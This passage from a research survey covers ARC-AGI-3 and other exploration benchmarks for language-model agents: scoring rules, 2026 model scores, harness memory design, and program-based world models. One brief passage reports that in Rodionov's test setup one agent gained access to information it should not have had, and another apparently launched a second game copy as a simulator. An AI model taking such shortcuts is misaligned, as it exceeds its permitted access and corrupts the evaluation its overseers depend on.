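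The human baseline also includes exploration, because the people were playing for the first time. An agent therefore loses points only if it explores less efficiently than they did or makes poor use of what it finds.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four of five levels scores at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

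The weights reduce the penalty for exploring in early levels. In a game with six levels, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first level and matches it on the others scores 96.4. If the slow level is the last one instead, the agent scores 78.6. An agent can also make up for a slow level by beating the baseline on others. For example, it can take twice the baseline on the first level and still score 100 for the game if it earns 115 on each of the last five. An agent with a total of 100% has therefore completed every level, but it may have been less efficient than the human baseline on some of them, contrary to what ARC Prize writes.

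ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100. It changed both rules after finding a level in which one early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. A good explorer could lose points there through bad luck. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Scores from March to November 2026

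The first systems to make progress relied heavily on trial and error. The winner of a preview competition in mid-2025 scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those actions as it could. RHAE penalises this approach because every failed attempt counts.

At launch in March 2026, the four frontier models that the Foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves more of the model's earlier work.

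Other companies' models soon had similar results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of the later scores with the standard harness. The highest of these is 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness, percent | Provider adapter, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | not tested |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | not tested |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | not tested |
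| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | not tested |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (harness not stated) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Progress was much slower among smaller and cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November.

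Some of the models with these low scores do well on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the model infers a rule from examples it is given. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on that test, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but Sonnet scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had already reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at finding rules in supplied examples but bad at games where it has to produce the examples itself. The games also require long plans and a good memory, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure exploration alone.

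### What each harness keeps between steps

In July, OpenAI's researchers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was playing so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. A reasoning model generates this reasoning before its visible reply, and may use it to interpret the picture, reject hypotheses and make a plan. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

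The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. Human baselines for the public games average about 93 actions per level, judging by the run by Lehmann and colleagues described earlier. A model that took that many actions could lose its record of the start of a level before finishing it.

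OpenAI made two changes. It kept the private reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The model also completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

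The provider adapter that ARC Prize introduced in September has the same two features. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, percent | Provider adapter, percent | Standard harness, cost | Provider adapter, cost |
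|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none", as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is 34 points above its best score with the standard harness.

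GPT-6 Astra played the same games in both conditions, so it was clearly able to choose good actions in them. It did worse with the standard harness because it lost information between turns. An agent that has forgotten what a key does may press it again, which lowers its RHAE score just as a badly chosen experiment does. The low scores from early 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the models were bad at deciding what to try.

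Retained reasoning also includes the model's interpretation of what happened. Kaelbling and colleagues' office robot could discard its log as long as it kept its belief. The standard harness instead keeps the recent part of the log and discards the model's reasoning about it, so the model's conclusions are kept only if it wrote them in its notes.

Reasoning harder each turn can partly make up for this loss. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The cost fell by almost half, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, extra effort made almost no difference, but scores were already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement.

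Without the adapter, scores fall by about 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and probably about 17 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable leads with the standard harness, but all three models score within three points of one another with the adapter. Fable may lose less because it writes more useful notes, but nobody has published a comparison of the models' notes.

Memory does not explain all the progress since July. TNW criticises a widely repeated comparison, which it had itself published, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, scores still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. There is no matching pair of scores with retained reasoning. Retaining its reasoning helped Sol a great deal, but it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

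*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend mainly on perception, not planning. A model that receives the grid as thousands of numbers may have trouble recognising the objects in it. But Claude Opus 4.6's result in *ARC-AGI-3*, described earlier, shows that changing only the harness can raise a game's score from zero to nearly 100%. Perception may limit weaker models, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in different harnesses, unless the model recognised objects correctly and then forgot what they were.

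### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure almost certainly comes from runs with the provider adapter, since a model that efficient on nearly every level would have scored far more than 62.7%.

The comparison favours the model in one respect, because testers had little reason to think for long before pressing a key. They earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes that the model's computation has no effect on its score. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while testers earned roughly $13 to $16 per attempted game, plus the bonus. Neither the testers nor the models knew that actions counted, but the models had been trained to reason before acting.

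Still, 96% would be hard to reach by guessing. A player who knows a game's rules and goal can finish in far fewer actions than a first-time player, mostly because the first-time player spends actions finding them out. To beat the median so consistently, GPT-6 Astra must have found the rules with few experiments, planned very efficiently once it knew them, or both. RHAE combines exploration and execution, so it can't show how much each contributed.

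The model's notes give some idea of how it tracked a game. According to ARC Prize, it expressed the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording the state and planning moves. In one public game, its notes recorded the current level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of several mechanisms ("L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…"). They also listed which control performed each operation. The notes reduced a picture of 4,096 cells to a short list of values and rules for changing them. Other systems, including the one described in *Schema* (2026), write the game as a runnable program.

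Such notes are a world model, but may be incomplete. A player can win without knowing what happens in a part of the level it never visits, or what a key does in a situation that never arises. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match people's efficiency, or even their sequences of moves, without learning the same abstractions or revising the same hypotheses.

### Systems that run offline

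The Foundation holds its annual competition on the platform Kaggle, where entries run on limited hardware without internet access and so can't use the largest commercial models. On 4 December 2026, the Foundation announced the results of the ARC-AGI-3 track. According to Faisal, the research company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won a mid-year prize with a small open model that, according to ARC Prize, plays by writing and running Python code.

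*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, though that figure isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final result. The system used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card, and had nine hours to play. It tested its hypotheses with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. These files remained available when the model's context filled up.

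These files serve some of the same purposes as the reasoning that the provider adapter retains, but people can read them. A list of ruled-out hypotheses is especially useful when every action counts, because it can keep the agent from using actions to repeat an experiment. Frieder's system had no separately trained exploration policy and did no training on the test games, but one of its two final submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the files' contribution can't be determined from the score.

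The winning entry in the competition's paper track was also about memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model its full history of observations and actions and let it search that history with code. The model can wait until it has a question to decide which past observations matter, whereas a model that writes notes has to decide in advance.

### Disputes over what the scores mean

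In March, the Foundation decided to leave harnesses off its official leaderboard and give every model the same short prompt. It wanted to measure a model's own ability to adapt, and a harness can contain strategies that people worked out by studying the games. OpenAI's two settings contain no such strategies. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and argues that a test without them does not reflect how people use its models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. They also disagreed about whether the test had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

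Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gives only the 99.9% and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The adapter score is the better measure of how well a model can explore, because the standard harness removes conclusions that the model had already reached. The standard harness gives every company's model the same kind of memory, but it hurts some models much more than others. However, outsiders can't read the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, so they can't check which observations led the model to a rule.

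Scores also depend on which games are used. The Foundation does not allow scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. The near-maximum public scores that Lehmann and colleagues reported could therefore partly reflect design choices that suit those games. This is much less likely for the scores in the main table above, which come from the semi-private set, though there is a small risk of leaks because those games pass through the companies' servers. The competition's fully private games avoid that risk.

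*ARC-AGI-3* warns that even though the test games are hidden, a company could generate large numbers of similar games and train a model on them. It suggests that this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, partly because Gemini 3's reasoning used their colour numbering, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. But a model that had played thousands of small grid games might still have learned which experiments are usually useful, an advantage that the human testers didn't have.

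In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and welcomes its symbolic world models, which he has advocated for years. But he thinks nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that the games are narrow in scope, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

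Marcus offers no test of his forecast, but exploration is easier in these games than in many other settings for three reasons. When the rules are deterministic, an agent can learn what a key does in a given state by pressing it once, whereas it needs several readings to work out AutumnBench's noisy treasure sensor. Nothing happens while the agent thinks. A level also ends as soon as the player meets its goal, which confirms success. Someone trying to find out why a shop is losing customers gets no such signal and has to decide whether the explanation is right and whether to keep looking.

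## Whether writing the world model as a program helps

An agent can keep its world model as written notes, or it can write the model as a program and test moves in it before making them for real. ARC-AGI-3 counts only real actions, so a program that predicts a game well could greatly reduce the number an agent needs. Several teams built such systems in 2026, and some scored close to 100% on the 25 public games. But when researchers ran the same system with and without the program, the difference was usually modest. The newest models finish almost every public game even without being asked to write a program.

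Earlier systems had an easier task than agents in ARC-AGI-3, which get only a picture and so also have to work out what the objects are. WorldCoder (2024) used a language model to write a Python program that models an environment, correct the program when experience contradicted it, and plan with it. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) points out that people had to describe the objects to WorldCoder in advance. PoE-World (2025) combined many small programs into one model and could handle environments that involve chance.

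### From a picture to a plan

Tycho, the system that Lehmann and colleagues built, uses a program in six steps:

1. The agent decides what to keep track of. This could be a list of objects, the whole grid, or something the picture doesn't show, such as a hidden counter.
2. It writes functions that set up the starting state, apply an action, draw the resulting picture and determine whether the level is over.
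3. It replays its past actions in the program and compares each predicted picture with the real one.
4. If they differ, it repairs the program and replays the record again.
5. It searches the program for a sequence of actions that wins the level.
6. It carries out that sequence in the real game, and stops to reconsider if a picture differs from the prediction.

If the agent can't yet predict part of a picture, such as an area about to scroll into view, the program can leave those cells blank. Blank cells don't count as errors, so the check also reports how much of the picture the program predicted.

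Replaying the record can expose a common mistake, in which an agent correctly sees what an action did in one place but draws the wrong general rule from it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls this mistake "True Local Effect, False World Model".

In one Tycho run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the program predicted that an orange patrol would move out of the way when the player walked into its square, but the patrol exploded. After the system added a rule for such collisions, the program reproduced all 168 recorded moves that the check graded. A search through 33 states then found a 12-move route, which the agent followed to the end of the level.

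A failed search can also reveal a wrong assumption. On a level of another game, the same model assumed that every piston extends downward. The program searched all 6,888 states it could reach under that assumption and found no way to win. The agent then proposed that each piston extends away from the surface it is mounted on, which made a solution possible. The first move of the new plan tested this idea by showing which way the pistons pointed. The agent noted that the plan still relied on an untested ability of pistons to carry a piece upward, which the twelfth move confirmed. The agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

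### What the program can leave undecided

A program can be useful before the agent knows everything, as in the game with the hidden move budget described at the start. After the first move, the budget could be anything from 43 to 127, so the next bar could show 61, 62 or 63 cells. The program can list all three pictures as acceptable. The second bar then narrows the budget to between 43 and 51.

These budgets run out at different times, so Tycho treats them as separate hypotheses and plans with one of them. The agent doesn't need to use moves to find out which is right, because ordinary play will narrow the range. After the fourth move, the bar rules out budgets below 47. After the fifth, only 50 and 51 remain, and after the ninth, only 50. If the agent has a route shorter than 43 moves, it can ignore which budget is right.

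### Four ways to use a program

In July 2026, Lehmann and colleagues compared four versions of Tycho on the 25 public games, using Claude Opus 4.8 in all of them. Every version could run Python, keep notes and consult a full record of the game. They differed in who maintained the world model:

- With no world model, the agent did not have to write a program of the game.
- With a single agent, the model that played the game could also write and edit the program.
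- With a builder on request, the playing agent could ask a second agent to write or repair the program.
- With automatic repair, the harness called the builder whenever the check found a problem, and also at each new level and after each failed attempt.

The builder could give advice, but only the playing agent could act in the game. Each version played each game once. Scores here and in the rest of this section are RHAE percentages.

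| Version | Score | Games finished | Levels finished, of 183 | Moves predicted correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 79.07 | 19 | 157 | | $6,110 |
| Single agent | 85.36 | 19 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| Builder on request | 88.49 | 21 | 166 | 16.2% | about $6,510 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 18 | 162 | 88.1% | about $9,020 |

The prediction column uses the program as it stood before each move, and covers only moves where the program ran and produced a picture. The program was more than five times as accurate with automatic repair as with a builder on request, but the score was 5.4 points lower with automatic repair.

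An agent can know exactly how things move without knowing what it is supposed to achieve. In a game with a gripper and blocks, the builder, which ran on request, repeatedly reported that its program reproduced every observed move. But the agent had never seen a level end, so it had to guess the goal from the display. It used the program to make long plans for reaching several arrangements of blocks. None of them won, and after 314 actions it had not finished any level.

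That example doesn't explain the overall ranking, because the version with automatic repair finished all eight levels of the same game. The limit of 3,500 language-model calls per game may have mattered more. The version with automatic repair reached that limit in five of the seven games it failed to finish. It called the builder 1,192 times across the 25 games, compared with 147 for the version that asked for help. With a higher limit, it might have finished more games.

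The difference could also be due to chance. When Lehmann and colleagues resampled the games, the builder on request scored anywhere from 6.7 points lower to 16.4 points higher than automatic repair. Its 9.4-point lead over no world model was clearer, with a range of 4.0 to 15.8 points. These ranges show how much the results depend on the choice of games, but not how much they would vary if the same system played the same games again.

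Most of Tycho's high score didn't depend on the program. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.79% on the same public games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 79.07% in Tycho without a world model. The best use of a program added another 9.4 points. The runs differed in reasoning effort as well as harness, so this division is rough, but Tycho's tools, memory and the extra computation evidently mattered a great deal.

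The winning version also made little use of its planner. The logs contain only 11 readable plans from the builder, though the true number is higher because the logs cut off long plans. The agent followed none of these 11 to the end of a level, but in one game it did finish a level by carrying out a 13-move plan exactly. Still, searching for routes can't explain most of the gain. The agent may have benefited from the builder's other advice, or simply from having a second agent examine the evidence.

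### Newer models finish the games either way

In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and ran each version three times. They also changed the harness to let an agent commit to several actions at once, with an optional check that stops the sequence if something unexpected happens. The agents finished 1,196 of 1,200 games. Every combination of model and version averaged at least 98.68%, so the remaining differences were in the number of actions and the cost. The table shows the averages for a run of 25 games.

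| Model | No world model | Single agent | Builder on request | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 actions, $26 | 6,623, $35 | 6,531, $91 | 6,516, $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 actions, $49 | 6,763, $62 | 6,449, $161 | 6,277, $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 actions, $142 | 8,092, $146 | 8,247, $134 | 7,050, $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 actions, $164 | 7,234, $158 | 7,177, $160 | 6,791, $449 |

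The two GPT models wrote and used programs without being forced to. On games that both versions finished, they took about 4% to 6% fewer actions with either kind of builder than with no world model. When the two Claude models could choose, they called the builder or edited the program through the editing tool only once in 12 runs of 25 games. Their results with a single agent or a builder on request are therefore effectively repeats of the version with no world model.

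The Claude models also took fewer actions when the harness did the repairs automatically. Claude Fable 5.2 took 12% to 14% fewer than in the other three versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 took 6% fewer than with no world model. With automatic repair, 42% to 79% of each model's actions matched a plan from the planner, compared with 5.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 in July. This suggests that the plans saved actions, although nobody tested agents that had the same programs but no planner.

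With automatic repair, GPT-6.2 Astra took 737 fewer actions per run than with no world model, but the cost rose by $286, or about 39 cents for each action saved. That price would be worth paying in a laboratory where every experiment uses up costly materials, but not in a video game.

A perfect score on the public games became much cheaper. Claude Opus 5 achieved one in July for $2,986, and a single-agent run with GPT-6.2 Sol did so in November for about $31, with almost the same number of actions. Cheaper models and a better harness both contributed to the drop in cost. All four newer models came out after the public games, and the researchers had developed Tycho on some of those games, so the near-perfect scores don't show that a program is unnecessary in unfamiliar or harder environments.

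### How complete the program has to be

The results suggest that an agent can play very well with an incomplete world model. In July, Tycho scored 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's final programs reproduced every graded move on 182 of the 183 levels. Claude Opus 5's did so on only 150, yet Opus 5 needed 14.5% fewer actions.

A program can also simplify a game on purpose. On one level of the game with the hidden move budget, Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the 4,096 cells to a map of 9 by 13 rooms showing the player, the goal and the hazards. The program could still predict 98% of the picture from this map, leaving out only the row with the bar that shows the remaining moves. A search of 189 states found a 13-move route that removed a hazard on the way, and the agent used it to complete the level.

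Plans can succeed when the program is wrong. In the November runs with automatic repair, the game behaved differently than the program predicted during 31% to 45% of the plans that finished a level. The builder corrected the program, and the agent continued with the same sequence of actions. The mistakes evidently didn't affect the rest of the route.

To win, an agent only needs to be right about the goal and what will happen along its route. Behavioural equivalence requires correct predictions after every possible sequence of actions, so good play is weak evidence of a complete world model. In the July comparison, for example, none of the programs predicted any of the few recorded deaths that the researchers could check. An agent that avoids danger sees few deaths, so it has little evidence about what causes them.

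### Which part of the method helps

The July comparison varied who maintained the program, but other work has tested the parts of the method. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described a system that combined a program, repeated simplification, replay checks and planning. The system played well, but the study's design couldn't show which of these parts mattered. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore added them one at a time.

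The simplest version had to keep a written description of the game and could run Python, but didn't have to maintain a simulator. The next version also had to maintain a program, which could take any form. A third version was regularly prompted to replace special cases with general rules, because a simple rule that fits a short record is more likely to hold in new situations. The full version added a fixed structure for the program, templates, and tools that checked whether the program reproduced every recorded picture exactly.

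Each version played the 25 public games once with each model and level of reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Program with simplification | Program with simplification and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

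Requiring a program didn't reliably help by itself, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both levels of effort. Simplification raised the score in three of the four settings but lowered it in the weakest, perhaps because the agent was reorganising a program that wasn't yet correct. The full version always scored highest, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the text version, by Rodionov's measure. A better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than any of these changes.

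The smallest differences may be due to luck. In the bottom row, the full version got stuck in one game and scored 4.76 on it, while the text version scored 90.56. If the full version had matched that score, its average would have risen by 3.4 points, from 74.8 to 78.2, which is more than the 2.3 points that separate the two versions.

Rodionov later compared the text version and the full version with GPT-5.6 Sol, using an updated harness. At extra high effort, the text version scored 92.34 and the full version 98.97. At maximum effort, both finished all 183 levels. The text version scored 95.97 and took 10,111 actions, while the full version scored 98.77 and took 7,758. The human baselines add up to 17,135 actions. Together, the program, simplification and checks still saved nearly a quarter of the actions, but used more than three times as much computation.

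The version with the strictest checks always came first in these tests, but automatic repair came third in Tycho's July comparison. In Rodionov's system, the agent that played the game also ran the checks and repaired the program, with no fixed limit on calls to the language model. In Tycho, the harness decided when to repair, a second agent made the repairs, and these counted toward a limit on calls. Accurate programs may therefore help when there are enough calls to maintain them and the agent understands them, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

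### Scores that include second attempts

Comparing whole systems is harder because some teams replayed games and kept the better result. Suppose a system scores either 40 or 100 on a game, with equal probability. Its average score is 70. If the team replays the game once whenever the first score is 40 and keeps the higher result, the average rises to 85, although the system hasn't improved.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues used such a rule in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, writes each game as a program, tests the program against the full history, and uses it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Claude Fable 5 replayed every game with a score below 80, and the higher of the two scores counted. They got a second result in the same way, using GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort.

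*PRO-LONG* (2026) takes a simpler approach, storing every observation, action and outcome in one log that the agent can search with ordinary programming tools. The agent doesn't have to write a world model, but it sometimes writes a program that simulates the game and searches it for a route.

| System | Model | Score | Must write a program | Reruns and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues, builder on request | Claude Opus 5 | 100.00 | No | One run |
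| Rodionov, full version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.97 | Yes | One run; a lasting technical failure restarts all 25 games |
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Fable 5 | 98.98 | Yes | Games below 80 replayed, higher score kept |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort levels | 95.35 | Yes | Games below 80 replayed, higher score kept |
| *PRO-LONG* | Claude Fable 5 | 94.6 | No | One run, up to 2,000 actions per game |
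| *PRO-LONG* | Claude Fable 5 | 97.4 | No | Some games replayed, higher score kept |
| Courtis and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 84.27 | Yes | Up to 2,000 actions per game |
| Courtis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.40 | Yes | Up to 2,000 actions per game |

Rodionov restarts all 25 games after a lasting failure because difficult games take longer and are more likely to be interrupted. Replacing only the interrupted games would give the agent a second chance at the ones it found hardest. Rodionov applied the restart rule once, after a computer rebooted. Rodionov also had to block shortcuts. In earlier versions of the test setup, one agent gained access to information it shouldn't have had, and another apparently started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator.

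PRO-LONG's first-run score of 94.6 is strong evidence that a searchable record can bring an agent close to a full score. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its general coding agent, AVO, scored 100% with Claude Opus 5, finishing all 183 public levels. NVIDIA deliberately had AVO interact directly with the games instead of requiring an explicit programmatic world model. AVO can still write code when it needs to, so its result doesn't show that agents can do without code-based computation.

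Frieder's competition system, described earlier, also kept reusable scripts, but its score of 75.56% doesn't show how much they contributed. The competition uses different games, so the score doesn't belong in the table.

### Using a program to decide what to test

Courtis and colleagues pair their program with a record of what the agent has yet to explain. Their system, OPINE-World, keeps uncertain ideas in ordinary language and turns them into code later. It also counts the outcomes of each action on each type of object in each context.

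The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state should always have the same result. If clicking on a blue tile sometimes changes its colour and sometimes does nothing, the agent must have missed something, such as whether the tile touches a wall. OPINE-World looks for a distinction that separates the two outcomes. It then gives each group of observations a priority for further testing:

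priority = 1 − (number of times the most common result occurred) ÷ (1 + number of observations)

An action the agent has tried once has a priority of 0.5. After ten attempts with the same result, the priority falls to about 0.09. If the ten attempts split evenly between two results, the priority is about 0.55. The agent therefore has a reason to test actions it has rarely tried and actions with inconsistent effects, even when its program contains no route to a goal.

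Without this layer, OPINE-World's score fell by 20.24 points. This large drop suggests that a program is more useful when it helps the agent choose experiments. But the layer also influences how the system organises its code, so better exploration may not explain the whole difference.

Courtis and colleagues say their system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4%. This overstates the gain somewhat, because the lower figure matches the model's score on the harder semi-private games. The model scored 4.79% on the public games with the standard harness.

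### Agents that have a simulator but use it badly

An agent given a world model may still fail to benefit from it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian and colleagues gave agents a simulator, but the agents hesitated, analysed too much and misinterpreted the results. According to Lehmann and colleagues' summary, agents rarely used the simulator, misused its predictions when they did, and sometimes performed worse when they had to use it.

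Using a simulator is difficult partly because the agent has to keep simulated events separate from real ones. If it simulates opening three doors and then opens one, it must remember that it has seen only one of the rooms. Tycho handles this by never adding simulated states to the record of the game. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents also state a hypothesis before they consult a simulator, so that they know what they are using it to find out.

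### Programs for environments with uncertain observations

The programs in these games make one definite prediction for each action. That isn't enough when the same action can have different results, as when an agent searching a room might overlook the keys. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) introduces Pinductor, which uses a language model to write a POMDP as a program that includes probabilities for hidden states and observations.

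Pinductor learns from records of observations, actions and rewards, without seeing the true states. It can't check whether a candidate program had the right hidden state, so it calculates the beliefs the program implies and judges the program by those beliefs and the observations. The four-room search shows how such a check can work. Suppose the agent looks in the kitchen twice and finds the keys only the second time, although nobody has moved them. A program in which the agent never overlooks keys gives this record a probability of 0. A program in which it overlooks them one time in five gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 0.04, so it explains the record better.

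Along with observations, people give Pinductor a description of the task and a list of the kinds of variables that make up the state, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 agent has to find those variables itself. Pinductor also learns from a small set of recorded trajectories, so it tests whether a language model can build a world model from partial observations, but not whether it can choose which observations to make.

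## Household, navigation and building tasks, and attempts to improve exploration

In household and building tasks, agents explore to complete a task. For example, an agent asked to put a tomato in the fridge must first find the tomato. Models that handle such tasks well when everything is within reach have done much worse when they had to search. Researchers have tried several remedies, and most helped small or older models considerably, but there is much less evidence that they help the strongest models.

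### Searching a large house

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProcWorld*, tested language models in simulated homes with up to ten rooms. One task is to heat an object, and another is to put an apple in a bowl and then put the bowl on a countertop. At each step, the agent can go to a nearby object, walk to a spot from which it can explore further, go through a door, or use whatever is in front of it. It fails if it hasn't finished the task within 50 steps.

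In the text version, the agent reads descriptions that include coordinates, so it always knows its position. It still has to remember where it has been and which doors lead where. In the image version, it sees a 360-degree view with markers on the places it can walk to.

In the main experiment, the agent can reach an object or place in one step only if it is within a limited distance. The success rates and step counts below are averages for the strongest text models, and the last column covers all 12 text models.

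| Distance limit | Success, percent | Steps used | Share of actions spent moving, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.19 | 18.51 | 53.5 |
| 3 metres | 38.03 | 36.84 | 64.4 |
| 1.5 metres | 19.12 | 43.44 | 76.2 |

The drop in success has two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. With a shorter limit, the agent knows less about the house and needs more steps to cover the same distance. Reaching a fridge 12 metres away takes one step without a limit and at least eight with a limit of 1.5 metres, but the agent has only 50 steps in either case. Wang, Li and colleagues interpret the rising share of movement as inefficient exploration, but even a perfect searcher would have to move more. Comparing the agents' routes with the benchmark's expert demonstrations would show how much of the movement was unnecessary.

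The researchers also gave agents a map that let them return directly to any place they had visited. This barely raised average success across all models, from 14.02% to 14.45% with the 3-metre limit and from 6.08% to 6.73% with the 1.5-metre limit. Finding the way back was apparently not the main problem, although many of the small models almost never succeeded under either limit, so a map could hardly have changed their scores. With the map and the shorter limit, agents spent even more of their actions moving (79.0%). The map didn't help them decide when to stop searching and start using what they had found.

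Retrying didn't solve the problem either. Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on a failed attempt and tries again, gave the best results overall. Yet Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest text model in the study, succeeded at most 30% of the time with Reflexion under partial observation, compared with nearly 90% when it could reach everything.

A vision model of the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, succeeded in 21.69% of tasks in the image version. The text model scored 19.66% when it read descriptions of the same scenes, generated with perfect object recognition. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that vision models are better at spatial reasoning. A gap of two percentage points between one pair of models is weak evidence for this, especially since a picture contains details that a list of objects leaves out. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little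 about current models from these scores.

### Building with blocks

A household agent mostly needs to find things, whereas an agent in a building task can see every block but may not know how to make the structure stand. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) gives an agent a simulated robot arm, some cubes and their target positions in one of 51 structures. The agent can use ready-made actions, such as picking up a cube and placing it somewhere, or control the arm in small movements. It can try again over several episodes.

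A later version of the study, from 2026, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models solved most of the easy tasks, some with as many as nine cubes, but failed most of the hard ones. In one hard task, the agent has to build a leaning tower by propping blocks on temporary supports, adding counterweights, and then removing the supports.

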